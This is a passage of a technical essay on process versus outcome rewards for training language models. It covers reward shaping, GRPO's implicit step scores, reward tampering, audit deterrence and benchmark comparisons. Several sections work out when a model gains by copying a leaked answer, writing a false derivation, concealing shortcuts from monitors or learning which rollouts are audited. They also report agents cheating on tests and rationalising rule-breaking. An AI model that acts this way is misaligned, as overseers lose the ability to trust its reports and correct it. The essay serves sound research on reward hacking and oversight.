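A count of steps is still a poor potential, because padding seems to increase the total reward until the model submits its answer. An estimate of the chance of success is better. If the estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 when the model finds the right substitution and stays at 0.8 while it pads, the substitution gets a reward of 0.3 and the padding gets none.

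Other fixes stop step rewards from accumulating but still change the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't pile up, but can still change which rollouts score higher. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models can earn very high totals by repeating unnecessary steps, so it rewards the difference between neighbouring steps' scores instead. The differences cancel, and the total is the first step's score times a constant, plus the reward for a correct answer. Repeating steps then gains nothing, but two rollouts with the same answer can still earn different totals if their first steps score differently. *Stop Summation* (2025) values a solution by its worst remaining step, so extra steps can't raise the value.

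### Learning from totals alone

The shaping theorem concerns which policies are best, not how much data a learner needs to find them. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that step rewards reduce the data needed by less than one might expect when a learner works from a fixed set of recorded rollouts. One might expect a large reduction because a single final score doesn't show which of fifty steps earned it.

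In their setting, every step has a true reward. Process data records the reward of each of the H steps in a rollout, while outcome data records only the total. Their learner fits a step-reward function whose sums over rollouts match the recorded totals as closely as possible. It then uses that function to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any method that needs them.

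The fitted function might overrate one step and underrate another by the same amount, so that the errors cancel in the data. A new policy might then take only the overrated step. Requiring the data to cover whole rollouts is a simple safeguard, but it is extremely demanding. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 30 successive actions, it can be about a billion times as likely to produce that exact rollout.

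Jia and colleagues showed that covering individual steps is enough. Let C be the largest factor by which the new policy takes any action in any state more often than the recorded policy did, which could be just 2 in this example. With n recorded rollouts, the error in the new policy's estimated value is, up to a constant, at most

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here |𝓡| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. The proof relies on different rollouts passing through the same state. If the errors before that state varied a lot, the errors after it could not always cancel them, and the recorded totals would show a mismatch.

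"No harder" is meant loosely here. For a fixed error, the n in this bound grows with H³, so rollouts ten times as long may need a thousand times as much data. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is among the candidates.

The paper points out a more serious limitation for language models when discussing a related training method. If each token is an action and the state is all the text so far, two rollouts with different pasts never reach the same state. Covering every state and action then means covering whole rollouts, and the factor of 2 becomes a billion again. Step labels don't remove this problem, since the methods that use them need the same coverage. So the theorem gives little assurance about either kind of data for token-by-token text.

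Models in reinforcement learning generate new rollouts as they learn, which the theorem doesn't cover. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* and found an algorithm that needs only total rewards, provided that some fixed set of experience would cover everything the candidate policies might do. They also constructed a two-step task with a reward described by d parameters. In this task, a learner that sees each step's reward needs roughly d²/ε² attempts to come within ε of the best policy, while one that sees only totals needs a number that grows exponentially with d.

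In both papers, the total reward is the sum of the true step rewards, so it can already include a penalty for opening the leaked file and need not be an outcome reward in the sense of R(x, y). The theorems compare detailed and summary feedback about one fixed goal, and don't show whether copying should be penalized.

### Which step scores keep the goal

Developers often derive step rewards from outcomes by having a reference model continue from each step and recording how well it does. Jia and colleagues proved that one version of this method preserves the goal but another may change it.

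The safe version uses the step's advantage, which is the reference model's expected total reward after the step minus its expected total before. On average, the advantage equals the original reward plus a potential-based bonus whose Φ is the reference model's expected total. The unsafe version uses the Q-function, which leaves out the subtraction.

Suppose one first step leads to a certain reward of 0.6. Another leads to a point where a good second step earns 1, but the reference model always takes a bad one and earns 0. Summed Q-values give the first route 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and the second 0 + 1 = 1, so training favours the worse route. Summed advantages put the better route ahead by 0.4, which is the true difference in reward. Jia and colleagues prove that the reward lost by using Q-values can be at least 1/3 when total reward ranges from 0 to 1.

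### The step scores hidden in GRPO

Outcome rewards can also produce step scores without anyone designing them. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO with an outcome reward makes the same updates as a version that uses a PRM. Several rollouts in a group often begin with the same words, and their updates to those words add up. The sum of their advantages equals their average advantage times the number of those rollouts, so training treats the shared opening as if a PRM had scored it with the average reward of the rollouts that began that way. The proof assumes that every token has equal weight in the training objective and that each batch of rollouts is used for only one update.

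Rewriting GRPO as a process reward method doesn't make the reward process-sensitive. For example, a group might contain six attempts at the programming task. Three begin with the same command, which opens the leaked file, and all three pass. The other three share a different opening and derive the program, and one of them passes. The implicit PRM scores opening the file at 1 and the honest opening at one-third, against a group average of two-thirds. Copying scores higher because the implicit PRM measures how often a step has led to a pass.

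Sullivan and Koller trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics and measured how often its rollouts shared openings. Only 12 of 6,700 groups of six rollouts had no overlap. Two rollouts needed only to start with the same token to count as overlapping, but the proportion of text in shared openings grew considerably as the model improved.

They also found that GRPO can discourage the opening of the best rollout. Suppose six rollouts earn 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 and 1, and the best one begins with the same words as the two that earned nothing. Rollouts with that opening average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely. Their correction divides each token's contribution by the number of rollouts that share it. They tested it on a small artificial tree in which the best path shared its first move with heavily penalised paths. By the end of training, ordinary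 GRPO never took the best path, while the corrected version took it 75% of the time. With two small language models, the correction did better in 15 of 20 comparisons on mathematics benchmarks. Any step score based on outcomes has the same weakness, since a sound step can score badly because the current model usually goes wrong afterwards.

### Errors in the scorer

Under the shaping theorem, shaping preserves the best policies for whatever reward the designer starts with, so if the hidden tests accept a wrong program, they still accept it after shaping. Errors in Φ leave the goal unchanged only because they cancel by the end of the rollout, and when step scores don't cancel, the scorer's mistakes become part of the goal.

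The GPT-5.4 reader described earlier caught about 70% of copied work and wrongly flagged about 16% of honest work. If flagged work loses d, the honest route in the example above earns 0.6 − 0.16d on average, and copying earns 1 − 0.7d. Honest work then earns more only if the deduction exceeds about 0.74, compared with 0.4 for a reader that makes no errors. If a reader flagged honest and copied work equally often, no deduction would be large enough.

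Jia and colleagues' result on advantages does allow for errors. The loss from training on estimated advantages is at most about 2H√C times the typical error per step, where H is the number of steps and C now has to cover every possible policy. With 20 steps, a C of 4 and a typical error of 0.01, the bound is 0.8, where the best possible total is 1. Actual losses may be much smaller than this worst case. But C becomes very large if the model can write text unlike anything the scorer learned from, and training pushes the model towards whatever the scorer overrates.

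The theorems also assume that the scorer observes the state correctly. A bicycle's position is easy to measure, but a scorer of written reasoning has to estimate progress from text that the model produced. The model could raise that estimate by writing that it had checked a result, even if it had checked nothing. It would keep the resulting gain in reward under plain step bonuses, but would lose it at submission if the step rewards were in potential form.

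## Theory of incentives when the scored party writes the record

A model whose process record counts towards its reward can raise that reward by working differently or by describing its work differently. Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to show which of these the model could gain from. In these diagrams, a square stands for a decision the agent makes, a diamond for its reward, and a circle for any other relevant variable. An arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that one thing can affect another.

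### Paths from an action to the reward

Their running example is a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around. The user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. The reward function has one setting for diamonds and one for rocks, which determine whether each object in the goal area counts +1 or −1. The agent can flip a setting by standing on a particular tile. The settings are wrong at the start, so that rocks earn reward, but the user corrects them if the agent visits. An agent that maximises the reward it receives avoids the user, switches both settings to +1 and pushes all the rocks and diamonds into the goal area.

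The diagram of this task has two kinds of path from the agent's actions to its reward. One runs through the positions of the rocks and diamonds, which are what the user cares about, and the other runs through the settings. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if that thing lies on a path from one of its decisions to its reward. Such a path doesn't prove that the agent has a reason, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, a scorer might receive a record and ignore it.

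In another version, the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's limited view of the goal area. Certain tiles add a fake diamond to that view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens. The agent fills its view with fakes, walks to the goal area and earns the maximum reward without moving any diamonds.

The model that can copy a program from a leaked file makes two decisions: its method, which is to derive or to copy, and the account it writes of what it did. Under an outcome reward, the only path is from method to program to reward. A process-sensitive reward adds an arrow from the record to the reward, and there are now three paths:

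- method → program → reward
- method → record → reward
- account → record → reward

Designers want the method to affect the reward through the record, because this lowers the reward for opening the file. But the model's account also affects the reward through the record, so a false derivation can raise the reward. Removing the record from the reward would remove both effects. A log kept by separate software is safer because the model's account doesn't affect it, unless the model can access the log.

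Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has less incentive to tamper with the reward function's observations if it relies on them too, because corrupting them would deprive it of information it needs. Written reasoning is partly like this, since a model reads its own working as it goes and could get the answer wrong if that working were false. But a model that has already copied the answer doesn't need any working, so it can write any derivation.

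They also prove a result that seems to favour process rewards. If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a reward function based on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid input tampering by rewarding only that way of acting. They consider this impractical because a designer who could write such a function could usually program the behaviour directly. The result also assumes that the history is accurate, which may not be true if the model writes it.

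### What it takes to deter a hidden shortcut

Whether falsifying the record pays depends on the numbers. Suppose honest work on the programming task succeeds 40% of the time, and a success earns 1, so it is worth 0.4 on average. A shortcut succeeds 95% of the time. A monitor detects it with probability q, whether or not it succeeded, and the model then forfeits its reward and pays a fine F. On average the shortcut is worth

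0.95(1 − q) − qF

With q = 0.3 and F = 1, the shortcut's expected payoff is 0.665 − 0.3 = 0.365, slightly less than that of honest work, so the fine deters the shortcut. If the model only lost its reward when caught, the monitor would have to catch about 58% of shortcuts to deter them.

Now suppose the model can conceal the shortcut. Concealment lowers its reward by 0.05, perhaps because a longer record incurs a length penalty, and reduces the chance of detection from 0.3 to 0.05. With a fine of 1, the concealed shortcut is worth 0.95 × 0.95 − 0.05 × 1 − 0.05 = 0.8025, about twice as much as honest work. The fine would have to exceed 9.05 to deter it.

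| Shortcut | Chance of detection | Worth with a fine of 1 | Fine needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.30 | 0.365 | 0.88 |
| Concealed | 0.05 | 0.8025 | 9.05 |
| Concealed | 0.01 | 0.8805 | 49.05 |
| Concealed | 0 | 0.90 | No fine is enough |

For a concealed shortcut, the fine has to exceed (0.5 − 0.95q)/q, which grows without limit as q approaches zero.

A heavier fine also makes concealment more valuable. Before subtracting the effort of concealment, cutting q from 0.3 to 0.05 raises the shortcut's average reward by 0.2375 + 0.25F, which is about 0.49 with a fine of 1 and about 2.74 with a fine of 10. A model that still takes shortcuts under the heavier fine would therefore gain from hiding them even if that took much more effort.

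Monitors also make mistakes, so heavy fines fall on honest work too. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), a study of audits as a deterrent to gaming a classifier, finds that false positives and audit costs reduce the benefit of auditing and create what it calls an over-penalization trap. Fines might overshoot in the numerical example too. If the monitor wrongly flags 2% of honest rollouts, the fine needed to deter the concealed shortcut rises from 9.05 to 15.35, and honest work is worth 0.085. At 3%, the fine must exceed 23 and honest work is worth less than zero, so the model would do better to submit nothing if an empty submission earns zero and is never fined.

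Secret retries make deterrence harder still. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) considers someone who gains G if an audit misses their cheating and loses R if the audit catches it. Honesty is at least as good as cheating when the chance of detection is at least G/(G + R), so at 10% detection the loss has to be at least nine times the gain. But if the cheater can make five hidden, independent attempts and submit any one that passes, cheating fails only when the audit would catch all five, so the loss has to be at least 99,999 times the gain. A model that could test its records on a copy of the monitor would have a similar advantage.

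### When rare audits are enough

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) study what a developer can achieve by choosing how often to audit, how heavily to fine and what objective to train on. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 argument that inspections can be rare if the fine is large enough. Fines on people are limited by what an offender can pay, but a fine in training has no such limit because it is a number the developer writes into the reward.

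In the model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one, and also how much to conceal the unauthorised one. Rare random audits can deter every type of agent if evidence of the violation survives concealment, the agent can't learn before acting whether it will be audited, and the fine can exceed the reward for the task.

Suppose the developer in the numerical example audits one rollout in a hundred, and an audit exposes a concealed shortcut half the time. The overall chance of detection is 0.005, and a fine of just over 99 deters the shortcut. If concealment erases the evidence completely, the shortcut is still worth 0.90 even if the developer audits every rollout, whatever the fine.

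Gans and Holden express this as a threshold. For each kind of violation, they divide the agent's net gain by the probability that an audit still detects the violation after concealment. The developer needs an audit rate equal to the largest of these ratios divided by the fine. If the largest ratio is finite, a larger fine allows rarer audits. If an agent can erase the evidence for less than it gains from the violation, the ratio is infinite, and no fine or audit rate is enough. The developer then has to secure evidence that the agent can't erase, make the violation less profitable, make concealment harder, or remove some of the ways to conceal.

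A different problem arises if the agent can find out in advance whether a rollout will be audited. Suppose finding out reduces its payoff by 0.11. The agent can then take an open shortcut when there is no audit and work honestly when there is, so it is never fined. If the developer audits a fraction a of rollouts, the expected payoff of this plan is 0.95(1 − a) + 0.4a − 0.11. This exceeds the honest payoff of 0.4 whenever a is below 0.8, however large the fine. Gans and Holden prove that whenever an agent can learn the audit draw by giving up some payoff, there is a minimum audit rate that larger fines can't lower. Large fines make rare audits possible, but those audits are the most vulnerable to an agent that investigates its scorer.

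More auditing deters some violators, but the rest conceal more. The chance of catching them can fall, and the harm they do to third parties can rise. A developer who detects fewer shortcuts during training can't tell from that number alone whether the model takes fewer shortcuts or hides them better.

A developer can make the agent more risk-averse instead of raising the fine, so that it avoids a method that scores well under most evaluators and badly under one. Gans and Holden show that some finite degree of risk aversion deters an exploit if and only if the exploit's score, after a deduction for concealment, is lower than the authorised action's score under the evaluator that would expose the exploit. Deterrence therefore again requires an evaluator that can expose the exploit. Agents that still use the exploit after becoming more risk-averse conceal at least as much as before.

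On some tasks no authorised action can succeed. If stopping earns nothing, detection only forfeits the reward, and an unauthorised attempt has no other downside, then making the attempt is never worse than stopping. Gans and Holden identify this incentive as one cause of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems. Credit for stopping can make it the better choice, but the amount is hard to set. In the example, an open shortcut with a fine of 1 is worth 0.365, so the credit has to be higher than that. If the credit is above 0.4, however, the model earns more by giving up on ordinary tasks, where honest work would have succeeded 40% of the time. A developer who can't tell which tasks are impossible therefore has only the narrow range between 0.365 and 0.4 to choose from.

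### Rules as obstacles

A model can infer from a ban on using the leaked file both that the project's owners want it to write the program itself and what a monitor is likely to look for. Baum (2026) argues in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that reward optimisation can favour treating safety rules as obstacles to get around rather than as evidence of what people intended. The argument applies to agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a violation. It holds when breaking the rule earns more on average, after penalties, than keeping it. The concealed shortcut worth 0.8025 meets that condition, but the open shortcut worth 0.365 doesn't. The penalty therefore favours obedience in the open case, though it doesn't teach the model why the rule exists.

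Baum also argues that reward optimisation can favour motivated reasoning, which looks for reasons to support a conclusion that suits the reasoner, even when the reward does not directly evaluate the reasoning. This could happen through the update rule. Suppose the model reasons that the ban can't have been meant for a case like this one, copies the program and gets full marks. If every token in the rollout gets the same positive advantage, training reinforces the excuse along with the copying. The excuse benefits from the reward because it leads to the copying, so no scorer has to read it. Removing the arrow from the record to the reward therefore doesn't make written reasoning independent of the reward, since the reasoning still affects the model's choice of method.

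*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that models on all the tasks produced more motivated reasoning as training progressed, and used it to justify behaviour that contradicted their written principles. The researchers measured motivated reasoning by giving a separate language model the trained model's principles, the user's prompt and the trained model's reasoning, and having it rate the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated). The measure depends on how accurately the separate model rates the reasoning, and the researchers warn that the trained models' justifications can mislead monitors that read the reasoning.

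Training a model separately to respect the rules may not solve the problem. Baum points out that a model able to distinguish this training from ordinary task training can learn to obey the rules only during the former. More task training can also make it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps, but Baum expects the model to adapt again, and developers might have to stay ahead every time. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, address the same difficulty with a method that removes what the model learned from detected cheating instead of penalizing the cheating.

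### Records that the worker cannot rewrite

The theory is more favorable to process records when the worker can't alter them. In Ye's model, described earlier, the analyst can't change the first report after the investigation ends, and the employer can pay either for a correct final report or for agreement between the first and final reports.

The choice of record matters because the less care affects a record, the larger the bonus has to be. The smallest bonus that makes care worthwhile is the cost of care divided by how much care raises the chance of earning the bonus. In the earlier example with 80% repair, care raised the chance of correctness by 3 percentage points and the chance of agreement by 15. If care costs the analyst 0.03, a bonus for correctness has to be at least 1, while a bonus for agreement can be as low as 0.2. If reviewers repair only 20%, correctness requires 0.2 and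 agreement requires 1. An employer who can pay at most 0.5 therefore has to reward agreement in the first case and correctness in the second to make care worthwhile.

If the employer could compare the first report with the truth, a bonus of only 0.15 would be enough in either case. The employer can't make that comparison, so it pays for agreement instead.

Agreement between the first and final reports stops being informative when reviewers copy. Suppose each reviewer sees only the previous report and one new piece of evidence, which can favour one answer by at most four to one. If a careful first report is right at least 80% of the time, no reviewer has enough evidence to overturn it. The final report then always agrees with the first, whether or not the analyst took care. If careful first reports are less reliable than that, each further review makes agreement a better sign that the analyst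 took care, while the correctness of the final report becomes a worse sign of it.

Ye also proves that a summary of the history can't be a better basis for pay than the full history. The proof assumes that care affects the later history only by making the first report more accurate, and Ye's analyst can't revise that report. A model that writes its own reasoning breaks this assumption, because it can write to influence the score in any passage the scorer reads. The proof therefore doesn't establish that AI training should score everything a model did and wrote. A log of the model's commands, kept by other software, is closer to the kind of record Ye assumes.

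Some evidence is hard to fake even when the agent supplies it. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study AI agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown, and assume that an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. For example, a model that can prove a theorem might pretend that it can't, but a model that can't prove it has no valid proof to submit. They use this asymmetry to work out which behaviour a developer can bring about with incentives. A model can claim to have checked a proof without checking it, so the claim alone doesn't show that it did. A counterexample found while checking is better evidence, because a scorer can test it.

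Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a general condition for trusting a score. If the overseer's score is an efficient estimate, relative to the agent, of an action's true value, then maximising the score is the same as maximising the value from the agent's point of view. An estimate is efficient in this sense, roughly, if the agent can't predict the overseer's errors. The entry notes that this is difficult to ensure even when the overseer is smarter than the agent. The leaked file illustrates the difficulty, because the copying model has information about whether it opened the file, and a scorer that sees only the model's account can't check it.

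### Whether trained models maximise reward

All these deterrence results assume that the agent chooses whatever earns it the most after fines and risk. Gans and Holden acknowledge that an AI agent might not fit this assumption. An agent that uses the developer's resources for concealment may use up nothing of its own, and a nominal fine may not change which action it prefers.

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* defends the assumption as a shorthand. A system trained by trial and error behaves as if it were pursuing whatever training rewarded, and larger models trained for longer are better at finding actions that achieve it. On this view, when concealed shortcuts occur and earn more than the average rollout, the updates make them more common, without the model having to calculate anything about fines.

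But a model that learns this way responds only to rewards it has received. If no rollout contains a concealed shortcut, training can't directly reinforce one, however much reward it would earn. Fines, too, affect the model only once it has received them. With a detection chance of 0.005, about 199 concealed shortcuts escape for each one that the developer fines. A single fine of 99 would have to outweigh all of them, but it might come after the habit had formed, and many training programs clip or rescale extreme rewards. Gans and Holden avoid this difficulty because their agent understands the odds of an audit. Their case for rare audits therefore depends more on a calculating agent than their result on erased evidence does, since if no audit can find the evidence, there is no fine to anticipate or learn from.

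*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) found behaviour that fits poorly with a fixed drive to maximise a test score. The researchers gave AI agents coding tasks in which a test contradicted the specification. Five of the seven models cheated to satisfy the test, in 88% of the relevant episodes. When they added one sentence clarifying whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 episodes, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. Pressure made no difference once the agents had that sentence.

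An agent that cared only about passing the test would have kept cheating. A defender of the maximiser assumption could reply that the sentence changed what the agents expected a scorer to reward. The models' excuses are also close to what we would expect from Baum's argument. Some models called the tests "the source of truth", and others treated the ban on cheating as a rule for "the normal case".

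A more direct test comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI. They take versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and train each on invented documents describing the preferences of its grader and of another authority, such as users or the law. They then compare whose preferences each version follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, and did not reproduce the shift towards pleasing the grader. So this kind of training doesn't always make a model try to please its grader. Olmo 3 could still learn a shortcut that earns reward, even if it isn't trying to please its grader.

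Motivated reasoning in a model does not prove that reward shaped that model. Koghuashvili (2026), in *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, trained models to imitate the reasoning and answers of another model that already rationalised its choices. The imitators also learned to rationalise, without any reinforcement learning of their own. This could happen even when the examples came only from dilemmas in which no answer broke a rule. A developer could therefore remove every incentive to rationalise from its own training and still introduce the habit by training on another model's transcripts.

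Gans himself points to behaviour that the theory doesn't explain. In a post quoted in Weiß's *Joshua Gans über den HuggingFace-Incident* (2026), he writes that agents in the July incident sacrificed themselves for the common good, although their payoffs, as far as anyone knows, included no altruism towards the group. Bengio explains cooperation by arguing that agents with overlapping goals gain by working together. That accounts more easily for agents that share information than for one that gives up its own reward.

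## Comparisons of process reward and outcome reward

Since 2022 researchers have tested whether scoring steps produces better solutions than scoring final answers. Theory can show what a model stands to gain from a step reward, but not whether its solutions will be better. Most of the tests are in mathematics, where programs can check answers and people can check steps. Many use best-of-N selection and involve no reinforcement learning. A model writes N solutions to each problem. The researchers then select the one that a reward model scores highest and count how often it is correct.

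### Grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They measured two error rates separately. The final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. The reasoning error is the share of right answers whose working contains at least one wrong step, according to human raters who checked 200 right answers per system.

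All the systems started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters. Some were trained to imitate human-written solutions, which is a form of process supervision because the training covers every step. Others were given five worked examples, generated 96 solutions to each training problem and trained on those that reached the right answer, repeating this for several rounds. At test time, every system generated 96 solutions per problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model.

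| How the solver trained | How it chose an answer | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| On human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| On human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On its own solutions with right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| On its own solutions that an ORM scored highest | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |

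With majority voting, the two kinds of training led to almost the same number of wrong answers, although answer-based training needed only the final number for each problem, not a full written solution. Its right answers more often contained bad reasoning, but the size of that gap is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. The rates are 7.9% for answer-based training and 4.8% for the other kind if only mistakes that both raters saw count, and 31.7% and 18.0% if mistakes that either rater saw count.

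Training the answer-based system on the solutions that an outcome reward model (ORM) scored highest closed most of the gap, cutting its reasoning error from 12.4% to 5.5%, even though the ORM had learned from final answers alone. The ORM's predictions at each step matched human judgments of the steps 85% of the time, but matched the labels it had trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that it is easier for a model to learn to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They caution that this may hold only in subjects like mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer.

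The comparison between the PRM and the ORM is less informative. The two did about equally well, which is unsurprising because the PRM started from the ORM's parameters and learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions.

### Competition problems

Six months later, Lightman and colleagues tested process supervision under much more favourable conditions, using models based on GPT-4 to solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. Their labellers judged 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The researchers mostly showed them solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each of those had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed. The finished PRM scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct.

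The PRM selected a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both majority voting and an ORM at every number of candidate solutions, and its lead grew with more candidates. The ORM did only slightly better than majority voting. On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, with 100 candidates each, the PRM selected a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the ORM and 61.3% for majority voting.

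Those two reward models had different training data, however. The ORM's data had about ten times as many solutions, and the PRM's had solutions chosen to be difficult. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with smaller models, in which every reward model trained on the same solutions and the large PRM replaced human labellers. One reward model learned which steps were correct, up to the first mistake. A second learned only whether the large PRM had found any mistake, and a third learned only whether the final answer was right. The reward model trained on step labels performed best at every dataset size, from one solution per problem to 200.

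The reward model trained on the large PRM's overall verdicts also outperformed the one trained on final answers. Ordinary ORMs therefore do worse partly because answer checks accept solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Training on step labels worked better still, and the only information these labels added to the overall verdicts was the location of the first mistake.

### Where step labels come from

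Uesato and colleagues gave their human annotators a reference solution and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the solution. They counted every step before it as correct and every later step as incorrect. Lightman and colleagues also had labelling stop at the first mistake, but allowed a neutral label for steps that were misleading or unhelpful but technically valid.

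Having people read and label each step is slow and expensive, so many developers have a model estimate the labels by sampling instead. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes this method, which the Math-Shepherd system made popular. A model writes several continuations from the end of a step, and the step's score is the fraction that reach the right answer. For *VisualPRM* (2025), a PRM for questions about images, the developers sampled 16 continuations for each of about 2 million steps, or about 32 million in all.

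Sampled labels are noisy. If the model can finish correctly from some step 5% of the time, all 16 continuations will fail about 44% of the time, and the step will look hopeless. A bigger problem is that sampled labels, like the step scores hidden in GRPO, measure the chance of success and not whether the step is sound, so opening the leaked file would get an excellent score. A human labeller could mark the same step as cheating. A PRM trained on sampled labels therefore fails to penalize unsound steps that lead to success, much as an outcome reward does, even though it scores each step.

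### DeepSeek's decision

DeepSeek's engineers trained R1 without PRMs and scored reasoning tasks with programs that checked the answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the engineers had found learned reward models vulnerable to gaming in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining such a model takes a lot of computing power and complicates the training process. These reasons apply equally to ORMs, which DeepSeek also didn't use for reasoning tasks.

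According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which quotes DeepSeek's own account, DeepSeek's engineers tried PRMs early in the project and dropped them. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. DeepSeek presents these as lessons from experience, not as the result of a controlled comparison.

DeepSeek used its learned scorers for general requests only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead to reward gaming.

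### Fourteen subjects

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined whether step scoring keeps its advantage outside mathematics. It compared four reward models: an ORM and a PRM that gave scores directly, and an ORM and a PRM that first wrote out a check of the solution. In mathematics, with the human step labels from Lightman and colleagues' 2023 study, the direct PRM beat the direct ORM, as in that study.

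The researchers then used MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, history and engineering. This time, a language model labelled the steps. The table shows the results when a small Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each question.

| How the final answer was chosen | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 57.2% |
| ORM, direct score | 65.4% |
| PRM, direct score | 65.6% |
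| ORM, written check | 70.0% |
| PRM, written check | 64.3% |

The direct PRM no longer had a lead, and the PRM with written checks scored almost six points lower than the ORM with written checks. The same pattern held with solutions from four other models.

The reasoning still matters. The best ORM was instructed to verify the solution step by step before giving a verdict, though it used no step labels and no rule for combining step scores. Even the ORMs that scored directly depended on the steps. When Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, both ORMs became much worse at judging whether the answer was right. The written checks took roughly a hundred times as much computing time per solution as direct scores.

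Lee and colleagues attribute the PRMs' trouble partly to longer solutions, which give a PRM more chances to go wrong. Suppose a PRM recognises each sound step with 98% probability, its errors are independent, and it rejects a solution if any step looks wrong. It then accepts a sound five-step solution 90% of the time, but a sound 30-step solution only 55% of the time. The paper proves a related result for a PRM that multiplies its step scores. The expected squared error in the logarithm of the overall score is at least

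(σ² − 2kρ) · T

Here T is the number of steps and σ² is a lower limit on the average variance of the error per step. The term 2kρ allows for errors that partly cancel, where k is the largest number of steps between two errors that can still affect each other, and ρ limits how strongly they can cancel. The corresponding bound for an ORM doesn't grow with T, but only because the theorem assumes that the variance of the ORM's error doesn't depend on length. The measurements are more convincing. In the 14 subjects, the PRMs got considerably worse than the ORMs at predicting whether an answer was right as solutions grew longer.

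PRMs also have difficulty with solutions that recover from a mistake, because their training usually treats everything after the first wrong step as wrong. In ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with human step labels, 15.3% of solutions contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. The PRMs were particularly bad at predicting that these answers were right. This is a fault if the user only wants the answer, but if the user wants sound working, the PRM has correctly found an error.

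Inaccurate labels are another possible cause. When the researchers flipped some of the human labels in the mathematics data, the direct PRM performed much worse. A model's labels for steps in law or medicine are probably less accurate than human labels in mathematics. But relabelling the steps in the 14 subjects with a different model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, didn't improve the PRM that wrote out its checks, so bad labels may not be the main reason for its poor results.

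### Using both signals

The simplest way to combine the two signals is to add a PRM's average step score to the outcome reward. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Correctness* that this did worse than the outcome reward alone, because the model learned to collect step scores with long, repetitive solutions. They instead used the PRM only to choose which rollouts to train on.

The model generates more rollouts than training will use. A program separates those with right answers from those with wrong ones and ranks each group by average step score. It keeps the highest-ranked rollouts with right answers. To keep the two groups balanced, it selects rollouts with wrong answers either at random or from the bottom of their ranking. Training then uses the ordinary outcome reward. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

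| Starting model | Outcome reward only | Step scores added | Filter, random wrong answers | Filter, worst-rated wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

The filter doesn't change the reward function, but it still treats identical outputs differently. A rollout with a right answer and well-rated steps becomes more likely in future, while one with the same answer and poorly rated steps may drop out of the update. The dropped rollout receives no penalty, so a PRM error removes a useful example but doesn't train the model away from a valid method.

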